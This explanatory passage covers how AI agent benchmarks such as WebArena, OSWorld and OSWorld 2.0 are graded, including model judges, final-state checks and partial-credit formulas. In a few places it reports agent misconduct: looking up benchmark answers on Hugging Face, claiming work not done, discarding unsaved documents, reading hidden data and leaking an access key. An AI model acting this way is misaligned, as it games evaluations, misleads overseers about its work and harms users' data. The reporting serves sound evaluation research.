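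El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) made the main repair in *WebArena Verified*. They audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that didn't match their tasks. Agents now answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the data and for a status such as success, so the grader can compare dates as dates and numbers as numbers instead of searching a sentence for matching text. On the one agent they tested, this reduced false fails by about 11%. The software release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), drops model judges. It grades the agent's answer together with a recording of the requests the browser sent to the site, so researchers can regrade an old run without restarting the websites.

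A benchmark can lose tasks even when its sites are hosted locally. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 verified tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

### Live websites

Self-hosted sites also have fewer faults and interruptions than the real web. *WAREX*, a study from Microsoft, added network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to three existing benchmarks, including WebArena, and success rates dropped significantly. An agent that scores well on a self-hosted copy may therefore do worse on the real site.

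Evaluators can instead send agents to real websites, but the results are then harder to reproduce. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection based on real sites, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference solution. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and they promise to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but two agents tested a year apart will face somewhat different tasks and pages.

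Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they distrusted the scores on WebVoyager, a popular live benchmark covering 15 sites, where some agents reportedly succeeded on close to 90% of tasks. They wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, but only 22% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web. They also tested six other agents on Online-Mind2Web. Human reviewers judged that the best of these, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and that four of the remaining five succeeded on about 30%. These results are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

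*Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of the same benchmark, found that some tasks were ambiguous and that people ran them differently, which makes published scores hard to compare. Open access to the web also makes cheating easier. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used language models to search the logs of four agent benchmarks, and found agents looking up benchmark answers on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face instead of doing the task.

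Live sites also limit the choice of grader to human reviewers and model judges. Evaluators can't query an airline's database, and the cheapest flight today may not be the cheapest next month, so they can't grade against a fixed answer. Rules that check whether the agent visited certain key pages stop working when the site changes its URLs.

### How far model judges agree with people

Xue and colleagues' judge, WebJudge, works in three steps. A language model first lists the task's key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot from the run and rates the screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it uses the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded. WebJudge does not use the agent's closing message, because agents often report things they haven't done. With OpenAI's o4-mini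 as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 85.7% of runs.

*StructAgent* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for a similar judge, which matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs. The judge wrongly passed 7 runs and wrongly failed 14, so it understated the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement on the Online-Mind2Web runs of three older agents. Its judge also uses fixed rules and the recorded page requests, which can show whether the agent applied a search filter. This judge runs on a newer model than the judges it was compared with, so the page requests may not fully explain the higher agreement.

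These percentages depend heavily on the runs being judged. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, hired outside annotators to review 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by a small Microsoft agent, Fara-7B. They compared the annotators' verdicts with those of WebJudge, the judge from WebVoyager, and their own Universal Verifier:

| Judge | Model | Agreement with people | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
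|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 48% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 64% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 8% | 31% |

WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 64% of these runs, far below the 85.7% that Xue and colleagues measured on the same benchmark with other agents and reviewers. The figures in the table imply that only about one run in six was successful, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 84% of the time, only slightly below the 88%.

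Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. A judge can't be expected to do much better unless the human labels improve. When Rosset and colleagues showed the annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes they had missed, or reading the reasoning may have made them stricter.

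The choice of judge can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of agent. WebVoyager's own judge gave an agent built on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%.

### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) returns to self-hosted sites and combines all three kinds of evidence. It has 300 tasks for 20 web applications modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. In WebArena, changes an agent makes during one task remain for the next unless somebody resets the sites. WebArena-Pro starts a fresh copy of each application for every task, logs in, and opens the starting page. The agent can then take up to 50 browser actions.

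No two tasks share a template. Ninety-six tasks involve more than one application, and 79 depend on audio or video, for which agents can request a transcript or still frames. The builders discarded any task that a test agent solved on its first attempt. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also means that a score of 60% does not imply that an agent can do about 60% of ordinary web work.

People write a short list of criteria for each task. *Action* criteria concern the steps the agent took, and *outcome* criteria concern its answer or the final state of the site. A criterion can have others as prerequisites, and it fails if any of them fails. The agent completes the task only if every criterion passes.

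Three kinds of grader can decide whether a criterion passes:

1. A deterministic grader queries the application's records, for instance to see whether a booking exists, or looks for required text in the agent's answer. If only one result could be correct, such as an exact name, its verdict is final.
2. For other criteria, a failure leads to a heuristic grader, which looks for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took.
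3. If that fails too, a language model reads the record of the run and makes the final decision. It is the only grader for criteria that the first two can't check.

This order is meant to let later graders accept correct solutions that the rules didn't anticipate, which were WebArena's main problem. But a pass from an early grader ends the process, so later graders can't correct a false pass.

Kerboua and colleagues give an example from NextCloud, an application for storing files that also has a chat feature called Talk. The agent has to find out from a chat when a client meeting will take place and record it in a new file. There are four criteria:

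1. Action: the agent viewed the chat history of Project Alpha.
2. Action: the agent typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file.
3. Outcome: the file states that the meeting has moved to next Thursday.
4. Outcome: a file with that name exists.

Besides the success rate, they report a partial completion score, S = (1/n) × (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ), where n is the number of criteria and each b is 1 if that criterion passes and 0 if it fails. The score for the whole benchmark is the average of S over all tasks. Here is how four invented runs of the NextCloud task would score if none of the criteria had prerequisites:

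| What the agent does | Criteria passed | S | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the chat and creates the correct file | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Reads the chat but writes "next Tuesday" in the file | 1, 2, 4 | 0.75 | No |
| Reads the chat and types the file name, but never creates the file | 1, 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Learns the new day from a calendar entry and creates the correct file | 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | No |

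The second and fourth runs get the same score, although one would send the user to the meeting on the wrong day and the other did what the user wanted.

Prerequisites can make this worse. If criterion 3 depended on criterion 1, the fourth run would also lose credit for the file's contents, and S would fall to 0.5. Rosset and colleagues advise against letting one early mistake fail later criteria, because this penalizes the same mistake more than once. Some prerequisites may still be justified, since it makes little sense to give credit for the contents of a file that doesn't exist. Prerequisites affect only the partial score, because a single failed criterion already makes the task incomplete.

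The model judge is Qwen 3.6 27B, which Kerboua and colleagues chose because it is cheap and anyone can run the same version later. It agreed with human annotators on 89.5% of individual criteria. The annotated tasks had about 2.6 criteria each, so if the judge graded all of them and its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on roughly three-quarters of the tasks. The actual share should be higher, because other graders handle many of the criteria. The annotators checked runs by six models, but these did not include GPT 6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which have the highest scores.

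Those two models, running in the coding scaffolds Codex and Claude Code, each completed 62.3% of the tasks, and Kimi 3.1 Pro completed 60.7%. The partial scores put Kimi (73.8%) slightly ahead of Claude (73.5%) and behind GPT 6.1 Sol (75.0%). In one failed task, Kimi collected the details for a sales order from two applications and filled in the order form in a third, but reached the 50-action limit before saving it. All the agents did worse on tasks that involve several applications. GPT 6.1 Sol, for example, completed 52.1% of these tasks and 67.2% of the single-site tasks.

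The best result has risen since an earlier version of *WebArena-Pro* reported 37.0%, but better models don't account for all of the increase. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 29.3% of the tasks with a simple browsing scaffold and 48.0% with OpenCode, a coding scaffold that also lets the model run commands and edit files.

### Whether to grade the route

Action criteria bring back the problem that Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid by grading results. Criterion 2 of the NextCloud task assumes that the agent types the file's name into the website, but the coding agents in the study could also write a file on their own machine and upload it, which would leave the same file in NextCloud. Under a literal reading, agents that did this would fail the criterion. The model judge might pass them anyway, but then the result depends on how loosely it interprets the wording. Kerboua and colleagues' scores don't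 separate runs that failed only an action criterion from runs that left the site in the wrong state, so it's hard to say how often agents failed despite leaving the site in the right state.

Checking an agent's actions can still be useful, because some answers are easy to guess. One task asks whether a video shows any soldering. An agent that answers "yes" without watching has a fair chance of being right, so the task also requires it to watch the video and find the soldering iron. Such requirements don't catch every guess. When Kerboua and colleagues took away Gemini 3.1 Pro's access to audio and video, it still completed one task that depended on a video's contents, which they attribute to a lucky guess. A question with more possible answers, such as when the soldering iron first appears, would make guessing harder without requiring the agent to take particular steps.

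Other tasks include a step that matters for its own sake, such as a required identity check, so the definition of success should include an action criterion. But the user has no reason to care whether the agent viewed a particular chat or typed a file name in a particular box, so the definition shouldn't require those actions.

Rosset and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by reporting two scores. The outcome score is pass or fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score gives partial credit for how well the agent carried out the task, and doesn't penalise it for obstacles outside its control. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. If WebArena-Pro reported its criteria this way, the run that found the new day in the calendar would count as a success,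 and not visiting the chat would affect only its process score.

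## Computer use: grading the final state of a desktop

OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, grades only the computer's final state. After a run, a script checks files, settings and application data, and the agent gets full credit for the right result however it got there. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024 and a much harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. The best agents now score about 90% on the original, but when OSWorld 2.0 launched, the best agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks.

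### How an OSWorld task works

The agent works on a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that evaluators can return to a saved state before each run. The main version runs the operating system Ubuntu, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task, the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A run goes roughly like this:

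1. A setup script copies the document onto the virtual machine and opens it in LibreOffice Writer.
2. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, often as a line of Python code. For example, `pyautogui.click(640, 360)` clicks at that point on the screen.
3. The virtual machine performs the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent stops or reaches the step limit.
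4. A grading script retrieves the document and compares it with a correct copy.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page lists 369 tasks, though evaluators may leave out eight that require manual configuration. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 302 different starting states and 134 grading functions. The median task takes a person about two minutes. At launch, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent 12.24%.

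### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

A grading script is fair only if its author has foreseen every acceptable final state, which proved difficult even for tasks this short. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release, but AI companies and other users still reported about 300 faults over the next 15 months. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs, which took about ten people two months.

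The line-spacing task had one of these faults. The document has an empty line between the two paragraphs, and an agent changes that line's spacing too if it selects both paragraphs together, but not if it selects them one at a time. Either result is fine, but the reference solution allowed for only one. Other graders rejected spreadsheet formulas that were written differently from the reference but gave the same result.

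Like τ-bench and WebArena, OSWorld includes some tasks that are meant to be impossible, but a few turned out to be possible. For instance, the task writers assumed that nobody could make a certain change to the background of the code editor VS Code because its built-in options don't allow it, but agents found an extension that does.

The setup also had faults. In one task, the agent has to insert a picture at the cursor, so the setup script opens a document and presses the down arrow eight times. If LibreOffice is still loading then, the cursor is in the wrong place before the agent begins. LibreOffice could take a minute to open on a new cloud machine, and XLANG Lab found that agents' scores partly depended on the computer's speed.

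The tasks that used live websites had the problems common to all live benchmarks, such as CAPTCHAs and redesigned pages. For example, speedtest.net removed the export button that one task needed.

XLANG Lab mostly corrected the graders rather than the instructions, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. It also began running agents itself for a verified leaderboard. Other groups had been editing their own copies of the tasks, sometimes raising their scores, and had little reason to report the faults they found.

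### High scores on short tasks

When OSWorld-Verified came out in July 2025, the best agent scored 60.76%. A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. A June comparison by R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent highest at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

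These scores are well above the human score of about 72%. But that figure comes from the original study, before the repairs, so faulty graders may have failed some of the human participants too.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OSWorld uses Linux and open-source programs, whereas most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office. It also notes that agents can get a long way with typed commands and Python scripts. Grading only the final document doesn't distinguish an agent that found the right menu from one that edited the file with a script. Scripting probably doesn't explain all of the progress, because Claude Fable 5 earned its 86.0% in a leaderboard category that excludes agents with a separate channel for running code (although an agent can still open a terminal window with the mouse).

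*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmark's own creators, focuses more on the length of the tasks. It argues that scores above 80% overstate progress because the tasks are self-contained and rarely involve more than one or two programs. In a two-minute task, an agent has few chances to forget an instruction, and no email arrives halfway through to change it. Real office work often requires someone to collect facts from several places and keep them consistent for an hour or more.

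### The workflows in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark. Of the tasks, 76% involve at least two programs or web services, counting programs that agents chose to use as well as those they needed.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must:

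- read the employer's guide to find the right account codes and the rules for attachments;
- match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account;
- recover the employee's personal details from an earlier claim;
- revise the claim when a new email arrives;
- ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence before submitting.

The email account and the bank are among 31 websites that Yuan and colleagues host themselves. Many imitate commercial services under different names, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack. The different names stop an agent that closes a tab from going to the real Gmail by mistake. Each site stores its contents in a structured file. The task author edits this file to create the starting state, and the grader reads it after the run to see what the agent changed. Agents can still use the open web to look things up.

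A *simulated user*, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the agent's questions using only facts the task author supplied. This matters most in six tasks where the agent should notice a problem and ask about it. In one, the agent is filling in an application for a student visa document, but the financial certificate shows $12,000 and the programme costs $18,000. The agent should request a better certificate instead of submitting the form.

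In ten tasks, messages arrive while the agent is working. In one, the agent must fill in a purchase order under a manager's budget and vendor rules. While it works, the manager makes an exception for one item, then raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. An agent that reads the rules only at the start will fill in the order incorrectly, even if it makes no other mistakes.

Trained annotators proposed about 90% of the tasks, after studying tutorials, reading the software's documentation and trying the programs. Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals tended to involve unrealistic files or combine unrelated chores.

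### Checkpoints, judges and audits

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a required property of the final state, not a step in the run, so an agent can do the work in any order but gets no credit for a correct entry that it later overwrites. The *partial score* is the weighted share of checkpoints that pass, and the agent completes the task only if all of them pass.

Code grades most checkpoints. Language models judge things that code can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its context, by answering yes-or-no questions. Their answers determine 11.53% of the total credit, and at most half of the credit for any one task. Yuan and colleagues compared the judges with human graders on three saved states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge they chose, agreed with the human graders on 98.5% of the checkpoints it graded. If that rate holds for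 the whole benchmark, its errors affect about 0.2% of the credit.

Errors in the code could matter much more. Before accepting a task, Yuan and colleagues audit it in three stages:

1. A coding agent writes tests for the grader, covering the expected ways of solving the task.
2. Two people complete the task from start to finish. They check that the instruction is sufficient and that the checkpoints cover the main work.
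3. Several strong agents attempt it, which can expose solutions that the author didn't expect.

The reviewers look for false passes, where an agent could earn credit without doing what the user asked, for example by changing a site's stored data directly. Coding agents help by writing tests that try to fool the grader. If a task asks for the shortest walking route through several places but the grader checks only the places, an agent could pass with a driving route. The reviewers also look for false fails, where correct work loses credit over harmless formatting differences. They loosen the check if the range of valid answers is limited. Otherwise they make the instruction more precise or drop the task.

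The audits probably didn't catch everything. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the records of 432 runs by four models, then had people verify the labels. In 168 of the runs (39%), the failure plausibly involved a mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or grader recorded. This isn't the rate of false fails, because the label also covers expired website sessions and missing files, and a run with such a problem may have failed for other reasons too. It's still a large share for a benchmark checked so carefully. A second release in August changed both the tasks and the grading.

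### Results at launch

Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 500 steps per task. The table shows each model's best completion score in their main comparison:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
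| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

With 108 tasks, a score near 20% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference between the two Opus models could easily be due to chance. Running more attempts would help, but one pass through the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800.

The first three models in the table could send several actions before seeing the next screenshot. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to send them one at a time, it completed 13.9% of the tasks instead of 18.2%, although its partial score barely changed.

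Completion falls steeply as tasks get longer. To measure length, two annotators each gave a range for how long a skilled person would need, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints. These are the completion scores for the four models in that analysis:

| Human time (minutes) | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
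| 45 to 90 | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The groups are small. An agent that could complete 10% of such tasks would still have about a 17% chance of failing all 17 in the last group, so the zeros don't prove that the models were unable to complete any tasks that long. The overall decline is clearer, since every model did worse on the tasks above 137 minutes than on those below 90.

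Length isn't the only source of difficulty. Even in the shortest group, no model completed more than a quarter of the tasks, and agents had low partial scores on 44% of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour. One reason is that some things that are easy for people are hard for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved. Yuan and colleagues say that some tasks of this type are impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots, so a better model alone might not fix this.

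### How the agents failed

The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They more often failed because they lost track of the task. In the expense claim, an agent read the account codes, checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but some fields and supporting documents were wrong. Agents also missed new messages, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

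GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made different mistakes on the purchase order. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that one employee had given. These mistakes fit how each model usually worked across the 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and files in 77 of them, while Opus 4.7 did so in 15 and used the visible programs more in the rest.

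According to the labels, the most common problem, found in 383 of the 432 runs, was a final state that looked plausible or was partly complete but didn't meet the task's exact requirements. In 350 runs, agents kept retrying or rechecking things without getting further, and in 341 they stopped too early. GPT-5.5 stopped with important work undone or insufficiently checked in 90 of its 108 runs, and ran short of steps or time in only one. This would explain why raising its limit from 150 steps to 500 made almost no difference to its score. Less than 7% of any model's activity went into recovering from its mistakes or repairing them.

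### Damage that the score doesn't include

A final-state grader detects damage only if its author wrote a check for it. In one task, an agent published a project on GitLab, but the project contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Yuan and colleagues added eight checks for such side effects to some of the tasks and reported the results separately from the completion score, so an agent can leak a key without lowering its completion score.

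They also looked for runs in which agents bypassed the visible programs. GPT-5.5 did this in 27 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45, for example by changing system settings or forcing a program to close. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. GPT-5.5 also read hidden application data in 16 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in 14.

It's debatable how many of these shortcuts should count against an agent. Using a script instead of a menu may do no harm, but users would care if an agent discarded their unsaved work. An agent that reads data left exposed on a copy of a bank's website could also look more capable than it would be on the real site, which might not let it read that data.

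### Scores since the launch

Scores have risen quickly. Steel.dev listed these among its results in late November 2026:

| System | Who ran it | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Simular Sai | Simular AI | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |

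Yuan and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one release of the benchmark. Even runs on the August release differ. Anthropic says it modified tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI and Google used a subset of the August tasks that works offline. Snorkel AI and Simular AI helped create the benchmark, so their runs aren't fully independent.

The choice of evaluator may not matter much. Claude Opus 5 got a partial score of 70.6% in Anthropic's own run, about two points higher than in Snorkel AI's. That gap is small compared with the rise since June, when the best partial score was 54.8%, though changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise.

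Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, in a simulation of the delays a user would experience. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes on the same measure. Simular's agent has a partial score six points higher than Muse Spark 1.3's but completes fewer tasks, so a higher partial score doesn't always mean more finished work.

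## Milestone scores: giving credit for part of a task

A completion score isn't much use for comparing agents that fail almost every task. In 2024, the language models Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks in the AgentBoard benchmark, which hardly separates them. But AgentBoard also gives credit for intermediate results, and on that measure they scored 18.9% and 24.6%. Benchmarks calculate this credit in different ways, and the choice of method can change which agent scores higher.

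### Milestones that every route must pass

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, collected 1,013 problems from nine text-based environments, including household simulations, games and websites. For many of them, they divided the goal into subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent must open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises its *progress rate* from 0 to 0.25. The progress rate after step t is:

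r_t = the maximum, over all steps i up to t, of (1/K) × [f(s_i, g₁) + … + f(s_i, g_K)]

Here K is the number of subgoals, and f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if subgoal g_k counts as reached in state s_i and 0 if not. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent never loses credit for progress. For tasks where the current state can be compared directly with the goal, such as filling in a spreadsheet, f is instead a similarity score between 0 and 1.

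Four of the paper's authors tested whether the formula matches what people mean by progress by rating 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.95 on every task, which is encouraging, although the raters had helped to design the benchmark. The method also needs a single correct sequence of subgoals, in which an agent can take detours but can't skip a subgoal. Ma and colleagues therefore rewrote about 5% of the problems to rule out alternative sequences.

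Nobody can rewrite the live web in this way, so *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses *key nodes*, which are steps that every route to the goal has to include. For example, an agent asked to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes may arrive through the homepage or a search engine, and may apply its filters in either order. But it has to reach the page of upcoming films, select the adventure genre and sort the list. Where possible, the grader checks the page's address, because a redesign is less likely to change addresses than buttons.

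GPT-4 reached 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the tasks. Of the 684 tasks that still worked on the live sites, Pan and colleagues had dropped 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were too hard to define. Milestone benchmarks built this way will tend to favour tasks with one obvious route.

### Weighting the milestones

Some milestones are harder or more important than others, so a benchmark may give them more points. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company in which agents use internal websites, write code and message colleagues played by a language model. In one of its 175 tasks, the agent has to set up a database program. It gets one point for downloading the code, three for building the program (which requires changing a setting) and two for starting the server.

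The score for a task is half partial credit and half a bonus for finishing:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

S_full is 1 if every checkpoint passes and 0 otherwise. In Xu and colleagues' example, an agent acts as a project manager. It moves unfinished work to the next planning period (2 of 2 points), notifies the people responsible (1 of 1), and downloads some code but fails to run a script on it (1 of 2). It never writes the report (0 of 2) or revises it after feedback (0 of 1). It earns 4 of 8 points, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0, or 0.25. With 7 points it would score 0.44, and with all 8 it would score 1.

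The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Working backwards from the formula, we find that it earned 48.3% of the available credit (2 × 39.3 − 30.3), so the average score understates the share of the work it did. Finished tasks account for 30.3 points of the 48.3, so the model earned about 26% of the credit on average on the tasks it didn't finish.

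In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing points by hand, but they still have to decide what to average. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has several checkpoints, each made up of several checks. For example, a task to create a school presentation on the history of video games has checkpoints for the title slide (6 checks), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the images (4).

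Suppose an agent passes 6, 6, 3 and 1 of these checks. In the table, C is the number of checkpoints, and the agent passes k_j of the S_j checks in checkpoint j:

| Score | Formula | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Average successful checkpoints (ASC) | (number of checkpoints with k_j = S_j) / C | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Average checkpoint fraction (ACF) | (k₁/S₁ + … + k_C/S_C) / C | (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25)/4 = 0.69 |
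| Step fraction (SF) | (k₁ + … + k_C) / (S₁ + … + S_C) | 16/22 = 0.73 |

ACF weights every checkpoint equally, while SF weights every check equally, so the content slides count twice as much as the summary under SF. ASC is much stricter than either, because a checkpoint gets no credit if any of its checks fails.

These choices affected which model scored higher. GPT-5.5, reading web pages as text, beat Claude Opus 4.7, using screenshots, on ASC (20.6% to 16.7%). Claude was slightly ahead on ACF (42.5% to 41.9%) and SF (39.1% to 38.0%). Neither model completed any tasks, but GPT-5.5 finished more whole checkpoints, while more of Claude's passes were in checkpoints it only partly finished.

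### Two agents, three tasks

As the earlier lamp shop example showed, completion and partial scores can rank two agents oppositely. When they do, the formula for combining them can decide the winner. Suppose two new agents, A and B, each attempt three tasks in the shop, and each task has four equally weighted checkpoints:

| | Correct an address | Refund an order | Write a stock report | Completion score | Partial score |
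|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 | 33% | 42% |
| Agent B | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0% | 75% |

A wins on completion and B wins on partial credit, but they tie at 37.5% under TheAgentCompany's formula. A would win if the bonus for finishing were worth more than half the score, and B would win if it were worth less. A pass mark can also determine the winner. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed at 60% of its maximum score, so B would pass all three tasks and A only one.

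I don't think any of these formulas can settle which agent is better, because that depends on whether the shop checks the agent's work. If an employee checks everything, B may well save more time. If nobody does, A at least corrects one address properly, while B leaves three jobs that look nearly done but aren't.

Real agents show the same reversal. On AgentBoard, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% vs. 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% vs. 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command on tasks involving tools. The progress rate is arguably the fairer measure of the larger model's other abilities, but failing to end a task is also a fault.

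### Bank-World: the metric and the judge

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of banking work, shows that the ranking of leading models can depend on the scoring. Four models attempted 50 tasks at two simulated banks, eight times each. Half the tasks are single assignments. In the other half, a simulated manager supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions along the way.

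For a single assignment, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the agent meets, but failing any mandatory criterion reduces it to zero. These are the results from 200 attempts per model:

| Model | Mean reward | Full passes | Attempts with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 4 |
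| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 11 |

Gemini has a higher mean reward than Opus but fewer full passes. Gemini earned partial credit in 28 attempts, while Opus nearly always earned full credit or none.

Partial credit can distinguish between agents with similar completion scores. In one task, the agent has to update an equipment loan and pay two suppliers. Gemini passed fully once in eight attempts and Opus never did, so their completion scores are almost the same. But Gemini's usual mistake was to overwrite an earlier review note, and its mean reward was 0.94. Opus also lost the note, and in five attempts it overpaid the suppliers by $21,320. Its mean reward was 0.12.

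On the tasks with a manager, the ranking by mean reward depends on the judge. Opus leads Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510 when GPT-6.1 Sol grades the runs, but Gemini leads by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus grades them. The two judges agreed on 96.4% of the individual criteria, but a single disagreement over a mandatory criterion can turn a high reward into zero. Opus had the most full passes under both judges.

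These results don't establish that Gemini or Opus is better at banking tasks. Rupawalla estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, and the differences between models on the tasks with a manager were all inconclusive. On the single assignments, the data supported only Sol's lead over Grok on both measures and over Opus on mean reward.

### Why 27 checkpoints are not 27 separate tests

At OSWorld 2.0's launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had a completion score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, on tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints. If the agent passed each checkpoint independently with probability p, it would complete a typical task with probability p^27.25. For a completion score of 20.6%, p would have to be 0.206^(1/27.25), or about 94%, and the partial score would then also be about 94% rather than 54.8%.

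Starting from the partial score doesn't work either. If p were 54.8%, the chance of completing a task would be 0.548^27.25, or about one in 13 million. Differences in the number of checkpoints per task can't explain the gap, since even a task with five would have only a 5% chance of being completed.

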